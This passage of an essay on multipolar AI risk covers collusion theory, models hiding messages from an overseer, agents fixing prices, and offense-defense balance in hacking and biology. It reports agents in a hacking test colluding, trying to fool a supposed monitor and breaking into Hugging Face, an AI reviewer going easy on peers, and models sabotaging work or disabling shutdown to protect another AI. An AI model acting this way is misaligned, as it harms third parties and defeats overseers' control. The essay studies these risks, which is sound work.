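The "month" is the time it takes the others to notice cheating and respond. Suppose companies value a profit a year from now at 90 percent of the same profit today. If they take a year to notice a price cut, δ is 0.9 and at most ten companies can keep the agreement. If software notices within a day, δ is about 0.9997 and, by the same formula, more than 3,400 companies can keep it. Having many competitors would then do little to prevent collusion, at least where everyone can see everyone else's prices. An AI that secretly reports its partners to a human is harder to catch than a company that cuts its price.

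Copies of one model might cooperate without the threat of retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested strangers who play once will normally both defect.

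Hammond and colleagues explain that some decision theorists think very similar players should reason differently, because each can expect the other to make the same choice. A player who thinks the other will match its choice with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. On this view, it should cooperate if q is more than 5/7, or about 71 percent. Other theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. For predicting what AIs will do, how they tend to reason matters more than which theorists are right.

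The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a different solution in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Each player submits a program that plays the game for it and can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is word for word the same as itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing. This lets the players cooperate even if they play the game only once.

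Tennenholtz's program would defect against a copy of itself with one extra comma. Later theorists designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, even if the two are written differently. But nobody can reliably work out from a modern AI model's weights what it will do. Two copies of a model could confirm that their weights match, but their owners might have given them different instructions.

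AIs could also end their conflict by merging into a joint successor. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, discussed this in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging*. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over resources worth 100, and the war would destroy 20 of that. Each expects 40 from fighting, but about 50 from handing everything over to a successor that gives equal weight to both sets of goals.

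Human rivals could also gain by avoiding a war, but they can't build a ruler whose motives both have inspected. AIs could do so only if they knew how to build a successor with exactly the agreed goals. Each AI would also have to be sure the other wasn't holding back some of its computers.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that intelligence alone doesn't make AI systems collude. Collusion is easier for a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, know the same things and can communicate freely. People can make it harder by using many systems with different training, giving each one a limited task and limited information, and rewarding some for finding faults in the others' work.

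A single honest system might be enough to expose an agreement to collude. If each of 20 independent checkers has a 90 percent chance of joining it, the chance that all of them do is about 12 percent. If the checkers are copies that always make the same choice, that chance is 90 percent. Drexler's proposal therefore needs systems that differ in their willingness to collude as well as in the errors they make.

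Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, took the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so couldn't join their agreements. Human rivals have sometimes cooperated at the expense of outsiders too. European powers fought one another for centuries, but they divided up most of Africa largely by negotiation.

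In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another AI, with different goals, checks the designs for danger. The designer commits to sharing the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The two don't need to exchange messages if the checker can work out that the commitment is genuine. The designer could also hide plans for a new superintelligence in the design. A sufficiently capable checker would see that this new AI was built to divide the gains between them, but people would not.

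Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one AI can verify another's promises when people control what each of them sees and says. Separating the systems makes any agreement hard to reach and risky to trust if they can't verify promises, but it won't stop them from colluding if they can. Today's models can't do this, so Drexler's view fits them better. Yudkowsky is writing about far more capable systems, and it is unclear how capable they would have to be to verify one another's promises.

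People also have to be able to keep the systems apart, and current AI already makes this harder. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which one language model tried to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as two models from one developer might.

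### Experiments with prices

Simple programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let learning programs set prices in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Two programs earned about 85 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with normal competition. Three earned 64 percent, and four earned 56 percent. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival cut its own, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

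The programs gave the next round a weight of 0.95, while the simple formula requires only 0.75 for collusion to be worthwhile among four companies. The simulated market was more complicated than the formula's, but the results suggest that groups can become worse at colluding long before collusion stops being worthwhile.

Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised profit margins by 9 percent in markets with more than one station and by 28 percent in markets with exactly two. Assad and colleagues, who did the original study, found that margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted the software. They had to infer which stations had adopted it from changes in how stations set prices, so this is good evidence but not proof.

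Pricing programs can drive up prices without having learned to collude. In 2011, two simple programs on Amazon kept responding to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million.

Language models can raise prices much sooner than Calvano's programs did. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and sales and keep notes, but they couldn't talk to each other. Without being told to collude, they settled on prices above the competitive level. A small change in the instructions, such as a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales, had a large effect on prices. The agents' notes suggested that they were partly trying to avoid a price war.

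Later experiments suggest that collusion depends on how similar the agents are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that matched agents charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10 percent if one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7 percent if one had less data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't, because one led and the other followed. A world with a few leading AIs and many weaker ones might therefore have more collusion than a world of equally capable AIs that differ in patience or data.

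Agents that can talk to one another may agree on prices openly. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded three rival AI operators to charge the same prices, including $2.50 for standard items. The company had told the model to do whatever it took to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. This is a single case, and the instruction practically invited it. The scheme would also have been easy to detect by reading the operators' messages.

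### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

A striking case of unplanned cooperation began when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each AI agent in the test has to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

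OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned in six days at the company. They had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent.

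On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave a note where other agents would see it, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the message board and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they wrongly concluded that OpenAI was using an AI to examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag by cheating. Much of their later cooperation was an attempt to fool this inspector.

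The work became quite organised. The founder of the board passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task but a much larger budget. The second agent then began assigning jobs to hundreds of others, who often delegated parts of them. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this one agent. Agents also named owners for shared equipment and let others put a hold on a change or veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

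These rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote work that wasn't theirs.

Some agents took risks that could benefit only the others. Coordinators looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and asked them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another decided that its experiment was too risky for its own task and dismantled it. The investigators saw a few explicit trades of help for help, but most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

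The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents sought private data there that might reveal how the test was marked. About 700 joined, most on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

The investigators had an AI read the written reasoning of 100 agents and classify why they joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 wanted access to the marking system or information about it. A direct assignment or division of labour played a part for 25, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

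Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its unauthorised access. The group restrained a member in one case, when an agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the others to consent or veto, and the plan ended over ethical concerns.

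Refusing to join in didn't stop the attack. It slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI staff had already found agents using an improvised message board on 27 June, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

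### How much does the incident prove?

The agents had practised something like this in training. OpenAI trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In May, for example, an agent that couldn't get a file left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one training run that helped produce the main model involved, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

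OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but a developer can't count on every copy running with its safeguards, especially if the developer has published the weights.

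Almost all the agents ran on two OpenAI models, about 95 percent on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test environment also had nearly every condition that Drexler says makes collusion easier, because the agents were similar, had related tasks, and could build up a shared record over several days. Separating systems may well prevent collusion, but it is hard to do in practice. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents and failed.

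The agents weren't really rivals either. One agent's success took nothing away from another's, and any general method of cheating would help every agent that had an impossible task. Members of a price agreement are always tempted to undercut one another, but these agents had no such temptation. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves quickly and in large numbers when they want the same thing, but much weaker evidence that they would do so if their goals conflicted.

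The investigation itself came closer to a test of AI systems checking one another. Wijk and colleagues couldn't read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen access to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

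The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie. Its leniency may have been poor judgement. A reviewer from another developer might have been more critical, but nobody has published that comparison.

### Would systems from different developers cooperate?

Wijk and colleagues report that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so the behavior doesn't seem to come only from OpenAI's training. But groups of agents from different companies could still oppose each other. The investigators attribute all or nearly all of the July attack to OpenAI's models.

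Such groups might not find it hard to meet. Some of the agents in July also exchanged files through outside services that agents from any company might use, including Hugging Face itself. Agents from different companies would easily understand one another, since most leading models read the same human and programming languages.

Systems from different developers could still share some goals, such as avoiding shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested models from American and Chinese companies in invented situations in which another AI was about to be shut down. Some models deliberately introduced errors into their work or disabled the shutdown process to protect the other AI, although nobody had told them to.

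This kind of cooperation would undermine mutual checking more directly than price-fixing, since an AI that protects other AIs is unlikely to report them. But the researchers designed the situations to bring out such behaviour, and the models had little to lose by protecting another AI. A harder test would reward competing developers' models for reporting one another and measure how large the reward had to be before they did so.

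## Can the many contain the single worst actor?

Even if nearly every AI system reported the misconduct it saw, one system, or one person with a capable model, could still do terrible harm if nobody could stop the attack in time. The worst actor might be a terrorist, a careless company or an AI that no longer obeys anyone. Adding more AI systems adds defenders, but it also adds systems that could turn out to be the worst actor.

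### The weakest link

Whether many careful people can make up for one careless one depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that efforts simply add up, but Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other possibilities. On a low island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest part. Everyone's protection X then equals the smallest individual contribution:

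X = min xᵢ

Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as it would if several countries tried to deflect the same asteroid and one success was enough.

In his reply about Dr. Evil, Altman assumed that efforts add up, so that the decent majority wins. Critics of a multipolar AI world think it is more like Hirshleifer's island. Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest links, because a landowner whose neighbours have all built two-metre walls has a good reason to build one too. But that reason doesn't move a terrorist, who wants the flood, and it may not move a careless developer, who may not realise that its wall is low.

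If N independent actors could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability q of doing so in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each of 1,000 actors independently has a 0.1 percent chance of carrying out a successful attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If defenders stop 99 percent of attempts, each actor's chance falls to 0.001 percent and the total falls to about 1 percent. So the dispute is mainly about how well defence works.

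| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Yearly risk with 1,000 actors | Yearly risk with 10,000 actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

If ten times as many people get access to a dangerous capability, defenders have to cut the share of attempts that succeed by 90 percent to keep the risk the same. Even a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to about 63 percent over a century.

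Attackers may also be able to try again. Someone with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt will probably succeed within 100 attempts. A hacker in another country might make that many in an afternoon, but a would-be poisoner arrested after the first attempt can't, so catching attackers matters as much as blocking them.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, uses similar reasoning in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). An attacker has to get past an AI's refusals only once, but if the developer also looks for suspicious use, the attacker has to avoid detection every time. For example, an attacker who needs to ask 50 questions, each with a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, has about an 8 percent chance of raising none. Barak would like developers to check who their customers are and investigate suspicious ones. Developers can do this when customers use a model on the developer's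 computers, but not when attackers run an open-weight model on their own.

### Inventions nobody can defend against

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) considers the worst case by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, "easy nukes", physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Governments might have to ban those materials, or cities might be destroyed one after another.

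Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless society leaves its current condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has little capacity to govern itself as a whole, and people have very diverse motives. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his paper, quotes his definition of devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

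Bostrom argues that for any action, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. If one person in a million would set off an easy nuke, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. He did not try to prove that a black ball exists. His remedies, much more preventive policing and global governance, would move the world away from a balance among independent powers.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a technology of this kind a "recipe for ruin". He says nobody yet knows of one, but he offers some candidates. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. At least two people later came up with plausible home-made designs, but as far as anyone knows they never built them, perhaps because they couldn't get the uranium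 or plutonium.

Another candidate is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones. Immune systems might not recognise them, in which case they could spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions.

Nielsen also describes people who might use such a recipe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, prospected for uranium in Australia and made chemical and biological weapons. According to one historian, police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It had money, scientists and a wish to bring about the apocalypse, but it wasn't very competent. Nielsen worries that AI will make such groups more capable.

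Refusals by well-behaved AIs would not solve this, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that just a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

### Does relative power matter more?

Barak rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and a leader whom he considers one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. Today's North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but now it is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per head. Barak concludes that the damage a misaligned AI can do depends on its strength relative to everyone else's, and that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence if aligned ones held much greater resources.

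Barak imagines measuring intelligence in units of computing power, with some going to attackers, some to defenders and most to ordinary business. The world is fairly orderly now because it spends much more on police, armies and other protection than criminals and terrorists spend on attacks. If AI multiplies the strength of both sides, he expects order to survive as long as defenders keep a large enough lead. He also expects aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare. He thinks killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing them in many small ones, so causing extinction would be extremely hard.

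North Korea is only a partly reassuring example. Other countries can't reliably stop its missiles, and having a thousand times as many bombs wouldn't stop one of North Korea's 50 from destroying a city. They rely on deterrence instead, which might not work on an apocalyptic cult or an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

A large lead may also be less useful than it sounds, because the attacker chooses the target. Suppose aligned AIs have 99 units of computing power, a misaligned one has 1, and protecting a target takes five times as much as attacking it. The defenders can fully protect 19 targets, and the attacker can pick a twentieth. The defenders may also face several new kinds of weapon at once. If they have an independent 90 percent chance of finding an adequate defence against each of ten weapons, their chance of finding all ten is only about 35 percent.

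Discovering a danger first doesn't always lead to a defence. When scientists realised how dangerous mirror bacteria might be, many of those trying to create them publicly gave up the research. This was sensible, but it protects people only if every laboratory in the world makes the same choice.

Barak argues that no level of intelligence makes a single misaligned AI fatal in every possible world, which seems right, but he does not promise safety. Whether aligned AIs will have the larger share of resources is a separate question. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Six thoughts on AI safety*, objected that AIs are so alike that if developers fail to align them, all of them will probably be misaligned for the same reason. In that case, the misaligned side might have the 99 units.

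### What changes when both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that giving attackers and defenders the same boost, as AI might, often changes the balance between them. For example, an invader can walk around a wall that covers half a country's border, but doubling the wall's length closes the gap. The defender benefits far more from the second half than from the first, even if the invader's army also doubles.

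Their model of hacking works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. While neither side has found them all, the number that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

A × (N − D) / N

Security experts call these flaws "zero days" because the defenders have had no time to repair them. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if both sides improve equally.

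| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and the defender later, because few flaws remain. But an attacker might need only one flaw, and in this example the defender has to find 99 of the 100 before the attacker has, on average, fewer than one left to use.

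The model makes some unrealistic assumptions, such as that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that a defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. AI might make this more likely, since different companies' models often have similar strengths and weaknesses. That similarity is a problem when one AI has to notice another's mistakes, but it would help here, because the defender's AI would often have already repaired the flaws an attacker's AI could find.

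Greater investment doesn't eventually favour the defender in every kind of conflict. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. If 100 missiles attack, about 4 hit the ship, and if both sides fire ten times as many, about 40 do. The defender could prevent this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They are less sure about swarms of drones, which can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. They leave pathogens for future work.

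### Hacking

Software is the best case for defenders, because a developer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers. In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", meaning that a mathematical proof would show that it does only what its designers specified. He thinks wide access to strong hacking models would then definitely make systems safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model fits Naam's expectation that break-ins will get worse before defenders win, but it can't be used to predict how long the bad period would last.

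AISI found that the best open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. This gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models several months to find and fix flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. June's surge in disclosed flaws suggests they are using this time. But if hacking ability doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus estimated, a lead of four to seven months makes the closed models only about 1.6 to 2.3 times as capable as the open ones.

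Four to seven months may also be too short. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. AI can write a fix quickly, but somebody still has to install it on old hospital equipment or factory controls without breaking anything.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to update their security, objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if companies invest in defence. An organisation that spends nothing on defence falls further behind every time attackers get better tools, however well others protect themselves. Wide access to AI might therefore make large technology companies more secure and small firms less secure.

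The weakest-link rule doesn't apply to most hacking, because a break-in at one small firm isn't usually a catastrophe. The total damage matters, and so does the average level of security. Power grids and weapons laboratories are exceptions, and so are attacks by an AI looking for computers to run on. A misaligned AI trying to copy itself out of its owner's control can use whichever computers are easiest to break into, as long as they have enough processing power.

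In *Balance of terror*, an Open Forum essay, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that a stable balance would emerge among 8.3 billion people with superhuman tools, when strategists struggled to find one for two nuclear superpowers. He also raises the same worry about timing, that a wave of attacks might do lasting damage before any balance emerged.

He also objects to the comparison with open-source software. Millions of volunteers can find accidental flaws in a program, but the main worry about open models is deliberate misuse, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. This criticism of the analogy is fair, but it doesn't show that the harm would outweigh the help open models give defenders.

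Showing whether attackers or defenders have the advantage today cannot settle this question. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), finding ways to shift the balance towards defence is probably more useful than asking which side it favours. One way is to give defenders a new model first, which would work better if the organisations that most need security fixes had somebody to install them.

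### Engineered disease

Defence against disease is much slower, because a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and produce, and can't reach everyone overnight. A virus also spreads by itself, so an attacker can harm many people with few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

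A better model may not be enough to defend against a worse one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model, which might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. According to the paper, the strongest developers also lose their lead in a field if AI approaches the limit of what is possible there, and safety then depends entirely on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

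For now, the need for laboratory skill may protect people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without completed the core steps, a difference well within what chance could produce.

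The participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, but even this difference was not quite statistically significant. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect on completion.

The trial is better evidence than a multiple-choice test because participants did real laboratory work. But it took place in the summer of 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. It also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

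Zuckerberg suggests that biological attacks have been rare because they are less profitable than hacking. He also expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. Both points are reasonable, but Aum Shinrikyo wasn't trying to make money. Wroe argues that if the most dangerous use of AI needs special treatment, a balance of power can't be very reliable for other uses. That doesn't follow, because different threats can need different defences. But the need for special treatment does mean that the balance-of-power argument is weakest where one attacker could do the most harm.

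Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most detailed case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He is answering a scenario that Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published that April. In its worse ending, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, he argues, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings.

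Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Without immunity in the population, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. The three measures together would divide this by 18, to one or fewer, so the outbreak would stop growing. But he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and a factor of 10 would leave each patient infecting between 1.2 and 1.8 people.

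The measures would also have to reach almost everywhere. Suppose each patient would normally infect 15 people, and a fifth of infections happen in places with no sensors, filters or other defences. Each patient would still infect about three people there, more than enough to keep the disease spreading. Gaps in poor countries, crowded homes or public transport could therefore make the defence fail for everyone.

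Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but thinks even a partial defence would help, because a powerful AI would be less likely to attack if the attack might fail. He admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror bacteria or killer drones the size of mosquitoes, although he expects defences against them to be easier to imagine than defences against a sudden, complete victory.

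His argument also requires that local authorities control their own security, that the leading AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and that it does not persuade people that defence is unnecessary. On hacking, he expects developers eventually to find every serious bug before they release a program. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have a personal AI that warns them when a more powerful one is manipulating them. Decision-makers such as politicians and civil servants would need one first.

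All this defensive equipment would probably come from AI too. If the best AIs were working together against humanity, they could design filters that didn't work or sensors that ignored a particular virus. Buterin's defence is therefore more plausible in a world with several independent AIs than in the scenario he criticises, where the leading ones have combined into one. He similarly writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead, so he wants AI technology to spread widely enough to prevent that. But he also wants to slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, because defences take time to build.

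He compares his approach to armouring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. If it worked, nobody would need to know in advance who the worst actor was. It also wouldn't require a central authority with enough surveillance to catch every attacker, and he fears a powerful AI could take over such an authority. But it needs a defence against every kind of attack, and nobody yet has one against mirror bacteria.

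### Accidents during tests

The worst actor doesn't have to be malicious. In 2026 several companies' models broke into other organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

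Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his letter about the balance of power. They quote Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, who asked what makes Meta think anyone could control something exponentially smarter than the models that had already done this.

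These were among the best-funded developers in the world, and at least some of them had set out to test for dangerous abilities. If each developer had an independent 20 percent chance of such an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 67 percent with five developers and 89 percent with ten. These numbers are only an illustration, but new developers may well have less money and experience for keeping their tests isolated.

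More developers don't necessarily mean more accidents, though. A single company that did all the world's AI testing might run just as many tests and make just as many mistakes, but it could correct its procedures everywhere after the first mistake. Separate companies have to learn from each other, and Anthropic disclosed its breaches only on 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

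The accidents also give some evidence for the other side. Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents, and Zuckerberg says the company relied on widely available open models to repair its weaknesses. So other people's AI helped contain these systems, at least after Hugging Face noticed the attack. Defenders would not get that second chance if a test released a dangerous virus.

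## Do more competitors push safety standards down?

Developers could avoid many accidents by testing more slowly and carefully, but a company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. A few companies still dominate the market, but the OECD thinks they face high competitive pressure.

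Economists and AI researchers have built several models of how competition affects safety standards. In most of them, a race can lower standards, but the models differ on when extra competitors make this worse.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

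A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means ability matters much more than risk-taking.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues think this lack of knowledge is close to the real situation in AI research, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

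Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the cut gains it ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

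If this is more than 1, they take every precaution. With μ = e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Adding teams makes everyone less careful because each team is less likely to win. A team suffers from its own safety cuts only if it finishes first, but a small cut improves its chances of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has.

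### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, counterintuitively, that teams take more risks when they know more. The table shows the probability of disaster from their formulas when e = 1.

| Teams | μ | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own ability | Everyone knows everyone's ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
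| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by cutting safety. If everyone's ability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as it can without letting the runner-up overtake it. Its safety level is the gap in ability between the two, divided by e. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. In this version, extra teams add danger only because they make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

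Extra teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters a lot, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

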